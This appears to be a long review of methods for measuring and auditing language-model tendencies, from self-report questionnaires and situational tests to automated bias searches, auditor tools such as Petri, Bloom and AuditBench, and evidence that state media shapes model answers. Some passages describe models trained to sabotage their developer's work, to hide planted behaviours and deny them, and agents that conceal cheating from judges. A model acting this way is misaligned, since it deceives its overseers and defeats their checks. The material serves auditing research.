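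The two questionnaires agreed closely in the larger models trained to follow instructions. The average correlation between their scores for the same trait was 0.90 for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but close to zero for models with only pretraining. The researchers also checked whether scores for *different* traits were less closely related, because all the traits would correlate in a model that gives a flattering answer to everything. The average strength of those correlations was about 0.39 for Flan-PaLM 540B, which passed, and 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which failed.

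These results come from comparing prompts within one model. When a prompt makes GPT-4o answer one questionnaire like an extravert, it answers the other like an extravert too, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o is more extraverted than another model. The two questionnaires also shared the same instructions and answer formats, which could have shifted both scores together. Most of the external criteria were further questionnaires, so a model could meet them by describing itself consistently. The study did include some behaviour, and the models' social media posts also changed when the researchers told them to adopt a personality at a particular strength.

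In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave models further training on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky options in economic decisions, without describing it. The models could then describe what they had learned. One that had learned to write insecure code said that its code was insecure. Since the training examples contained no such description, the answer is hard to dismiss as a memorised self-description.

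These findings and the gap can all be real, because the studies compare different things. Serapio-García and colleagues compared personas, Betley and colleagues compared models with and without extra training, and Contreras compared finished products. Personas and extra training can create much larger differences than those between commercial assistants, and large differences are easier to detect. If a tendency varies with standard deviation *s* and self-reports add independent errors with standard deviation *e*, the correlation between them is

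s/√(s² + e²)

When self-reports have errors of 1 point, the correlation is 0.89 for a tendency that varies by 2 points but 0.29 for one that varies by 0.3 points, even though the self-reports are equally accurate in both cases.

Small differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because people reliably saw differences in guardedness between Contreras's models. Developers may also train a model's self-description separately from its behaviour. If every developer teaches its assistant to call itself careful, the description won't show which assistants are. Betley and colleagues trained only the behaviour, which may be why their models' self-descriptions still matched it.

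To separate these explanations, researchers could train several commercial models to be slightly more guarded, and ask each model how guarded it is before and after the training. If each model's self-report rose but the ranking of the models stayed wrong, self-reports would be useful for monitoring changes in one model but not for choosing between models. Until someone runs this experiment, a self-report is best treated as a clue about what to test.

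### Situational judgement tests

Employers often describe a difficult situation to job applicants and ask what they would do. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google (2026) adapted these situational judgement tests for chatbots. They started with questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They rewrote each one to be about giving advice, because when a chatbot tries to see things from another person's side, that person could be the user or the user's friend. A language model then turned each of 155 statements into 16 dilemmas with two actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked each dilemma, and 2,262 passed.

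In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 told the user to book, but all ten people who considered it preferred to wait.

The researchers put the dilemmas to 25 models, 20 times each. The models answered in their own words but had to recommend one action, which an LLM judge recorded. When at least eight of the ten people agreed, even some of the leading models recommended the opposite action in 15–20% of cases. When people were evenly divided, a model typically gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time.

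The models also rated their agreement with the original statements about advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' recommendations. They used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, because even a cautious adviser should sometimes recommend acting fast. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

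The midpoints of the two scales don't mean the same thing, so that contrast is less damning than it sounds. The dilemmas are meant to make both actions tempting, so a model could sincerely favour thinking first and still choose speed in 55% of them. Comparing how models rank on each scale avoids this problem, but the rankings often disagreed too. Models that rated themselves as more impulsive didn't reliably give more impulsive advice.

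Situational tests are closer to real use than questionnaires, at least for a chatbot that gives advice. They still don't show what a model would do if it were booking a trip itself rather than advising on one. A realistic scenario doesn't guarantee validity either. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that such tests have often failed to measure the intended trait in people. Its own tests did well, but they were compared only with ordinary questionnaires, and it recommends checking them against behaviour.

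### Tendencies with an ideal range

Questionnaires and situational tests usually score a tendency from low to high. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead allow for a model to fail by having too little or too much of it. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a very cautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will try for the $500.

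In standard item-response theory, which test designers use to score exams, the probability of a correct answer rises steadily with ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the ideal band for this task, and *a* sets how steep the curves are. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1, and A is chosen so that the probability reaches 1 in the middle of the band. If *u* is infinite, so that the tendency can never be too strong, the formula reduces to the standard one for ability.

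For the choice of gambles, the paper puts the limits at −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a basic steepness of 1, which the method raises to about 1.65 for a band of this width, the formula gives:

| Risk aversion θ | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best choice | 17% | 54% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

A reckless model and a timid one both fail such a task, so it takes many tasks with different bands to tell them apart. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mark the band for each task using a written scale, then found the value of θ that made the tested model's pattern of successes and failures most likely. They checked the method by instructing models to adopt seven different levels of risk aversion. For most models and tendencies, the estimates correlated with the instructed levels at 0.9 or higher.

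The researchers trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, first using only the abilities each question required, then adding the ideal bands. They measured its accuracy by how often it gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. On six existing benchmarks, adding the bands improved this accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points when the program had to predict results on a benchmark it hadn't seen, and by almost nothing otherwise. The program used the bands marked on the questions, not the models' estimated values of θ, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that a score from one set of tasks predicts behaviour on another.

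### Validating an LLM judge

Nearly all these studies used a language model as a judge to score answers, and a poor judge can create a gap between scores and behaviour or hide one. Before relying on a judge, researchers should have at least two people label a random sample of the answers without seeing the judge's labels. The less these people agree with each other, the less researchers can learn by comparing their labels with the judge's. In Contreras's study, the human labellers agreed poorly among themselves about deference, as did the three judges, so a better definition of deference would help more than a better judge.

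Raw agreement can be flattering. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same label as people for 88 of 100 pieces of moral advice. If both had said "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise (invented figures), they would have agreed on 68% by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.88 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers should calculate it separately for each criterion the judge rates. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), a psychologist and a patrol officer checked an LLM judge's ratings of situational tests. Kappa averaged about 0.63 but ranged from 1 on some criteria to 0 on others, where the judge's ratings matched theirs no better than chance.

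The size and choice of the sample matter too. Taubenfeld and colleagues found no errors in 100 of their judge's decisions on a simple task, but the true error rate could still be up to about 3%. Contreras chose the 300 answers for human rating partly to cover the full range of the judges' scores, which uses the raters' time well but makes agreement look better than it would in a random sample.

A judge may be reliable enough to rank models but too unreliable to score single answers. The guardedness ratings from Contreras's judges correlated 0.60 with people's ratings on individual answers and 0.78 on the averages for each model. Judges' ratings can also track the wrong feature. Their verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so they measured little more than length, and adding more judges that share this error would not fix it.

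Evaluators should also compare the judge's errors between models. Suppose two agents each cheat in 20% of runs, but the second hides it better, so the judge catches 90% of the first agent's cheating and 60% of the second's. The judge will report cheating rates of 18% and 12%, and the second agent will look more honest.

When researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. If it flags 12% of answers, catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the estimated true rate is

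(0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 9.3%

Researchers have to measure the judge's error rates against human labels on the same kind of answers. They need to do this again whenever they change the judge, its instructions or the models it judges.

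## Searching for tendencies nobody thought to test

A planned test can find only what someone suspected. An auditor who varies the names on loan applications may discover a racial bias, but won't learn that the model also prefers applicants who write formally. Language models can widen the search by suggesting and testing many more possibilities than a person has time for.

The idea goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Ethan Perez and colleagues had a language model write test questions. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) still uses 135 categories from that work, such as agreeableness and willingness to defer to experts, each with 1,000 statements. The method made questions easier to produce, but people chose the categories,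 so they still had to suspect a tendency before they could test for it. Newer methods also automate the choice of what to look for.

### Proposing attributes and testing them

Arcuschin and colleagues built a program that looks for attributes of an application that change a model's decision but that the model doesn't give as a reason. They used it on 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. It works in five steps:

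1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each group.
2. A language model reads these 30 applications and suggests attributes that might affect a decision. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
3. For each attribute, the language model writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it, which produce matched pairs. A second model rejects attributes whose two versions also differ in other ways. This step removed 42% of the candidates.
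4. The tested model decides on the original applications and explains its decisions. The program drops any attribute cited as a reason in more than 30% of the explanations.
5. The tested model decides on the matched pairs in stages, starting with 20 applications from each group and doubling the number each time. After each stage, the program applies McNemar's test to the discordant pairs. It also drops any attribute that the model cites in more than 30% of them.

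Testing after every stage gives luck several chances to produce a false alarm, so the early thresholds have to be much stricter. Suppose 50 attributes reach the last step. The Bonferroni correction sets the final threshold for each at 0.05/50 = 0.001, which corresponds to 3.29 standard deviations. When the program has used a fraction t of the applications, the p-value must be below

2(1 − Φ(3.29/√t))

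where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. Halfway through, the threshold is about 0.000003. The program also drops an attribute once its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Together, these rules save about a third of the requests.

### What the program found

The seven models were Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. The program rediscovered biases that other researchers had found by hand. Every gender bias it reported favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities, by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. It also found three biases that a standard demographic audit would probably have missed:

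| Favoured attribute | Task | Models | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish fluency | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Good English | Loans | Both Gemma models, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal writing | Loans | Both Gemma models | 3.3 and 4.4 |

The job description had no language requirement. A follow-up test suggested that QwQ was reacting partly to an ethnic or cultural signal, not just to a second language. These three biases didn't consistently appear in the other tasks.

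The same search found the earlier example, in which Claude Sonnet 4 favoured loan applicants from minority religions by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications while rarely citing religion. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and acceptable in the other. The reported p-value (about 0.0000009) implies that around 350 decisions changed between versions, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Some of these changes are probably ordinary inconsistency, because the model answered each version only once.

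### Weak points of the method

The loan example also shows how the automatic edits can go wrong. In one version, the applicant, Miguel Garcia, has a Hindu affiliation. The model may have reacted to the unusual combination of a Hispanic name and a Hindu affiliation rather than to the affiliation itself. The model that checks the edits doesn't remove this risk, since its ratings were within one point of human ratings only 80% of the time.

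Many of the attributes overlap. The program tested gender by changing pronouns, first names or phrases such as "male Director", and reported each version separately. In hiring, this produced 11 findings of gender bias, including four from Claude Sonnet 4, across five models. The paper's total of 22 findings in favour of women and none in favour of men is therefore weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be. The findings also don't show which models are more biased, because the program may not have proposed the same attributes for every model.

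Language models propose the attributes, edit the applications and judge the explanations, so their mistakes can affect every step. The rater that decides whether a model cited an attribute agreed with people on 84% of 100 samples, and most of its errors were reporting citations that people didn't see. In a separate test, the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise each of 20 attributes. The program detected 34 of these 40 hidden biases and missed the other six because of this rater.

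The problem is worst for Grok, which often mentions an applicant's background. In one loan decision it described demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and the program counts even this dismissal as citing them. The program then drops the attribute, even if it affects the decision. It found nothing for Grok in university admissions, where it had dropped 87% of the attributes before testing them. An auditor who wants to find all of a model's biases, not only the unstated ones, should leave this filter out.

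### Having one model question another

Many tendencies don't involve a yes-or-no decision, and some appear only after several turns of conversation. Testers can look for these by using a second model as an auditor. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Version 3.0 appeared in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

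Meridian Labs' current documentation for *Inspect Petri* says that the auditor starts with a short instruction called a seed, such as to find out whether the target model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. The auditor invents the user, writes the target's background instructions and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. The conversation can last 30 turns, and if the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy, and cites the messages that support each score. Petri comes with over 170 seeds and 38 dimensions.

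For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors ran each target on 181 seeds, and three judges scored the resulting 362 conversations. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute scores depend on how many seeds give the target an opportunity to misbehave. If a model lies in half of the conversations where lying would help it, it will lie in 5% of all conversations when 10% of the seeds offer that opportunity, and in 15% when 30% do.

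Averages can also obscure the most important evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to conceal the sabotage. A colleague received audit results for these models and two harmless ones, without knowing which were which, and correctly identified all five within two hours. The automated summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had flagged nearly all the incriminating conversations, but they had little effect on averages over thousands of transcripts. For example, if 2,000 conversations each score 2 out of 10, raising ten of them to 10 increases the average to only 2.04. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and anyone who runs such an audit should do the same.

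Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, meant to make its audits look less like tests. According to Anthropic, Dish uses the target's real background instructions and the software that normally surrounds it. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), the auditor received real instructions, tool definitions and code. A model asked to tell an audit from a real session then mistook the audit for the real session 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The rate of cheating on tasks didn't change significantly, so the earlier, less realistic audits may have measured it reasonably well.

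### Counting a behaviour once someone has found it

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion to Petri, measures how often one behaviour occurs, whereas Petri explores many. The user describes the behaviour, and a model works out what would count as an example. A model then invents scenarios, another plays them out with the target, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. The current version, Petri Bloom, runs these scenarios with Petri's auditor and target.

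To check the scores, Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed Claude models to adopt ten quirks. Bloom distinguished the altered models from the ordinary ones for every quirk except self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself just as often. The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand, and the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked them similarly (a rank correlation of 0.86). They had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying Opus 4.1's mistakes, so it may do less well on other material.

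The choice of auditor can change Bloom's results. In one test, a model had been altered to become peppier as a conversation went on. It differed from the ordinary model by about one point when GPT-5 was the auditor, but by about six points with other auditors. The model that invents the scenarios can also affect the results. When the researchers had several models write political questions, Grok 4 produced more questions with a Democratic slant than the others. Reports of Bloom's results should therefore list the models and settings used. The results also don't show how often a behaviour occurs in normal use, because the auditor tries to provoke it.

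### Comparing the answers of two models

When a developer updates a model, its behaviour may change in ways nobody intended. Researchers can look for such changes by giving the old and new versions the same prompts and having a language model describe how the answers differ.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a model summarised each group in a sentence such as "Model A uses more tables". A judge then checked each sentence on 500 new prompts. *Frequency* is the share of these prompts on which the judge saw the described difference in either direction, and *accuracy* is the share of those cases in which the direction matched the sentence.

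One of the models had received extra training on risky financial advice. The method found that it gave harmful advice. The judge saw this difference on 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%), and it went in the predicted direction all 17 times (an accuracy of 100%). If both directions were equally likely, that would happen about once in 131,000 attempts. The method also found that this model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

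The method failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit that assumption, and the model rarely revealed it even on those. But when Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, they found an undocumented rise in the share of answers containing a table, from 0.7% to 13.9%, which they confirmed by counting the tables directly.

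Pope and colleagues use a stricter check. One language model reads 20 pairs of answers on a topic and proposes a difference between the two models that wrote them. Another language model sees that description and a single answer to a new prompt, and rates which of the two the answer fits better. The proposal passes only if the ratings differ significantly between the two models after correction for multiple tests. To test the method, the researchers instructed a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas and ran the search four times for each. In every run, at least one proposal identified the persona, even after they excluded proposals from prompts about that persona. This is encouraging, but an instruction to adopt a persona probably changes a model more than most updates do.

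They then examined a Llama model after other software had changed ten facts in its weights. A standard yes-or-no test showed almost no effect, but the model's written answers had begun to drift towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. At least one of the new facts involved Tirana, Albania's capital. In another model, trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 proposed differences passed when the prompts were about personality and values, but about ten of 50 passed when the prompts asked the model to complete sentences about people and things. Its answers had become vaguer and less accurate. The absence of any passes on the first set of prompts is reassuring about false alarms, and the contrast with the second set shows how much a search depends on its prompts.

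A proposed description can pass a test even if part of it is wrong. For example, "more formal, more cautious and more political" could distinguish two models even if only "more political" were true, so researchers need to test each part separately. Comparing two models also can't reveal a tendency they share.

### Testing the search itself

If a search finds nothing, the model may have no unusual tendencies, or the search may have missed them. To measure how well a search works, researchers train models to have a known tendency and check how often the search finds it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

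An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Conversation and many answers whose openings another model had written | 51.6% |
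| Conversation and many user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many continuations of plain text by the target | 58.0% |

Having the model under test write the user's messages can expose what it saw in training. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. When it wrote messages as a user, it invented people who worked at Anthropic, and the agent testing it then investigated how the model treated such people. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

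Petri's low score doesn't show that it is useless, because Sheshadri and colleagues used its first version with the standard seeds, which mostly concern sabotage and similar high-stakes situations. With the summaries, the agent discovered more often that a model deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them), but it noticed a strong concern for animal welfare less often (37 runs, compared with 60). The agent seems to have relied on the summaries and explored less on its own.

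The success rates also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Half the models learned it from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Having the model continue plain text worked best on models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% in one group, probably because they could reproduce what they had read. Nobody knows which group most resembles a commercial model whose tendencies arose by accident. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, since the agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed.

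Even so, these rates help put an unsuccessful search in perspective. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden tendency, and a search that would detect it 35.5% of the time finds nothing. If the search never gives false alarms, the remaining chance is

(0.20 × 0.645)/(0.20 × 0.645 + 0.80) = 14%

The search has lowered the probability only slightly. Repeating it with the same tools may not help much, because it could miss the same thing again.

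### Confirming a discovery on new prompts

A search examines many patterns, and some will look strong by chance. If an auditor tests 100 attributes that have no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the largest estimate will typically be about 5 points. That attribute's estimate will usually be closer to zero on new prompts.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false findings but doesn't make the estimated effects accurate. Suppose an attribute's true effect is 3 points, the standard error is 1 point and the threshold is 3.29 standard errors. The attribute can pass only if its estimate is at least 3.29 points, so every estimate that passes is too high. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effects as lower bounds because their strict rules exclude borderline cases. Those exclusions are a good reason to expect more biases than they found, but the sizes of the biases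 they did find are more likely to be exaggerated. They separated the 30 applications used for suggestions from most of the testing, but they used the same data to decide whether an attribute passed and to estimate its effect.

An auditing model may also look for the wrong kind of evidence. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had 11 models try to work out a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers and learning whether each set followed it. The models often proposed sets that fitted their current guess, though sets that broke it would have been more informative. Instructions to counter this habit raised their success rate from 42% to 56%. An auditor that suspects a model of flattery should likewise test it in situations where a flatterer and an honest model would answer differently, including some where praise is deserved.

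To confirm a discovery, researchers should write down the exact claim, the expected direction and the scoring rule, then collect answers to prompts not used in the search, including some from other settings. When Pope and colleagues compared an ordinary Llama model with a version trained to reason, the differences they had found separated the two models 74% of the time on new prompts about the same topic and 69% of the time on other topics.

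The new sample should be large enough to detect a smaller effect than the search reported. In the loan example, where about 14% of the decisions flipped, researchers would need about 800 new applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 3.7 points. They would need about 2,700 if the true effect is 2 points, which is more than the original search used.

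## Tracing a pattern to documents in the training data

Confirming a tendency on new prompts doesn't show where it came from. If a model describes a government warmly, the documents it learned from may have done so too. Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to work backwards from the answers to the data. Scientists call this an inverse problem, and it is hard whenever different causes would produce the same result.

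Suppose one corpus has four favourable documents about a government for every critical one, and a model trained on it gives favourable answers 80% of the time. Another corpus is evenly divided, but post-training raises the odds of a favourable answer from 1:1 to 4:1, so the model trained on it also gives favourable answers 80% of the time. Real models don't reproduce the proportions in their data this neatly. Still, when two models answer alike, repeating the same questions can't show which one got its pattern from the corpus and which from post-training.

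To get around this problem, Waight, Yang and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They argue that governments that control the media also influence language models through the training data, even if those governments have no power over the companies that make the models. The paper contains six studies, five of them about China. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers acknowledge that none of the six could prove the claim alone.

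### State media in an open corpus

Outsiders can't search the training data of ChatGPT or Claude, so the researchers searched CulturaX, an open corpus built from copies of the web. They compared its 189.5 million Chinese-language documents with news articles scripted by the Chinese state and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app.

*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website, describes how software split every document into overlapping five-word sequences and calculated the cosine similarity between documents. If neither document repeats a sequence, the similarity is the number of sequences they share divided by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sequences in the two documents. The threshold for a match was 0.2, which is the score of two documents that have 200 sequences each and share 40 of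 them (40/200).

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the corpus. The rate reached 24% for documents that mentioned the party's plenums, its major policy meetings. The researchers note that 1.64% is 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia, though this is partly because Wikipedia makes up only about 0.04% of the corpus. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have collected most of the material.

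Some of the matching documents may quote an official statement to criticise it. Finding the text in CulturaX shows that it was easily available, but not that any company trained a commercial model on it.

### Completing half a phrase

Companies might have filtered out state media before training. Waight and colleagues checked this by testing whether models could complete phrases from state media, since models can sometimes reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data. They chose 2,000 distinctive phrases, half from state media and half from ordinary web text in CulturaX. At temperature zero, they gave each model the first half of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending.

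*Memorization Evidence* scores continuations by edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The researchers divided this by the length of the text and counted anything below 0.4 as memorised. If the ending has ten characters, a continuation can have at most three wrong characters and still count as memorised. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and 10% of the state media phrases and completed the ordinary web phrases about as often or less often.

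This is good evidence that the models had seen text of this kind, but some completions could be false positives. Official Chinese prose is full of set expressions, so a model might guess an ending it had never seen. It might also have learned a phrase from a critic who quoted it. The web phrases are only a partial control, because ordinary prose may be less predictable than official prose. Official phrases first published after a model was trained would be a better control. If a model completed 8% of the old phrases and 2% of equally predictable new ones (invented figures), memory would account for about 6 percentage points.

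False negatives are probably much more common. A document that a model saw only once can affect its weights without the model being able to recite it. Developers may also train models not to recite, and the test leaves out refusals. The models completed few of the web phrases, even though these come from the kind of corpus that companies use. A completion rate of 5% therefore doesn't mean that a model saw 5% of state media, and a model with a rate of zero may still have seen some.

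### Adding documents to a model

The first two studies suggest that companies trained their models on some state media, but they don't show that it changed any answers. To test this, the researchers needed a model whose training data they could control. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open model. Its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. They continued its pretraining on scripted news, other state-controlled news or general Chinese web text, and compared the answers with those of a version not trained on any of these documents.

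After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original version in nearly 80% of comparisons on Chinese-language questions about China, where 50% would mean no change. The original version called China an autocracy, but after 64,000 articles the model denied this and described China as a democracy.

This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the data themselves, so it is the best evidence of cause and effect. But the 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a slight change of tone in most answers could produce it. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* also reports that all three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, with scripted news having the largest effect and general web text the smallest. The effect of scripting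 is therefore best measured by comparing scripted news with the other two sets rather than with 50%. The web text may have had an effect because it contained some state media, or because people writing in Chinese tend to be more favourable to China's government than people writing in English.

The researchers also warn that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. In a commercial model's training data, state media would be scattered among billions of other documents. The experiment shows that such text can shift a model's answers, but it doesn't show how far such text has shifted the answers of ChatGPT or Claude.

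### Asking the same question in two languages

The added documents affected answers in Chinese more than answers in English. The researchers therefore predicted that a model trained on Chinese state media would give answers more favorable to China's government when asked in Chinese, and they could test this on closed models.

Nine people compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. On questions that weren't about China, the result was no different from chance, so it's unlikely that the model is simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

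With language models as judges, the Chinese answer won 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Opus judged the Claude models, so these figures don't reliably show which company's models have the larger gap. A further study found the same pattern with questions based on what real users had asked.

These two studies show that the language of the question affects the answer. They can't identify the cause, and the evidence that state media is a likely one comes from the first three studies.

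### Thirty-seven countries

The last study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so that most text in the language comes from one media system. They asked about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English. The less free a country's media were, according to the World Press Freedom Index, the more often the answer was more favourable in the local language than in English. In countries with the freest media, the answers differed little between languages.

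A peculiarity of Chinese couldn't explain this result. But countries with controlled media differ from other countries in many ways. Turkmenistan is one of the researchers' examples, and there is little text online in Turkmen. A model that knows a language poorly might give vague, mild answers in it, regardless of who wrote the text it learned from. To separate the effect of media control from the effect of scarce text, an analyst would need to compare languages with similar amounts of text online but different degrees of media freedom. The researchers describe this result as correlational and rely on the China studies for evidence of the mechanism.

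### Repeating the studies on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and the commercial models it had tested were obsolete by the end, so the researchers repeated those tests on newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and put the results online. For *Model Audit*, they asked nine models 828 questions about six countries, in Chinese and English. A panel of six language models compared the answers. All nine models described China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across countries, the correlation between press freedom and the models' tendency to favour the government in the local language was −0.89.

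The newer models also completed more of the half-phrases, though part of that increase may come from changes to the test. The new scoring looks for the expected ending anywhere in a model's continuation, not only at the start. The researchers rescored the old continuations this way too, but those were limited to 64 tokens and the new ones to 256, so the new ones had more room for a match. The new models were also instructed to continue the text without commenting on it. Comparing state media phrases with web phrases for the same model avoids these problems, and the newer models still completed the state media phrases at least as often as the web phrases.

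Refusals are a larger difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the 828 questions in at least one language. The original paper sent refusals to the judges, where they usually lost, but the replication excludes those questions. In a hypothetical case, a model answers 76 of 100 questions in both languages, and its Chinese answer is more favourable 50 times. It refuses the other 24 in one language only. Excluding those 24 questions makes the Chinese answer more favourable 66% of the time. If every refusal counts as a loss, the figure is 50% when all the refusals are in Chinese and 74% when they are all in the other language.

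| Treatment of the 24 refusals | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Excluded | 50/76 = 66% |
| Counted as losses, all in Chinese | 50/100 = 50% |
| Counted as losses, all in English | 74/100 = 74% |

The same problem affects the comparison between countries. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of those questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. A good report would give the result both ways.

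A small gap between languages doesn't mean that a model is neutral either. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer won only 59% of the comparisons about China, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. To detect this, the researchers compared different models in the same language, and combined these results with the comparisons between languages in a Bradley-Terry model, a method also used to rank chess players. It gives each competitor a strength s, and the chance that competitor i beats competitor j is

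sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ)

According to *Cross-Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 40 times the average strength on questions about China, so it would give the more favourable answer in about 98% (40/41) of comparisons with an average competitor.

### Other explanations for the gap

Developers make many choices that could affect a model's politics. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positive its own description was. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights and equality. Chinese models were more critical of people regarded as dissidents in China (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

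The paper's title overstates its evidence. Buyl and colleagues note that a model's region of origin affects its training data, the languages it supports and the rules that restrict its answers, and that these influences are hard to separate. They tested models only in languages their developers officially support. YandexGPT therefore answered in Russian and English, while Claude answered in all six languages, so part of the difference between regions may come from the languages used.

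Differences between models from the same country are better evidence that developers matter. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while xAI's Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism. The two companies must have done something differently to cause this, though it could be their choice of documents. But a developer's general outlook can't explain why one model describes China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, unless the developer treated the two languages differently.

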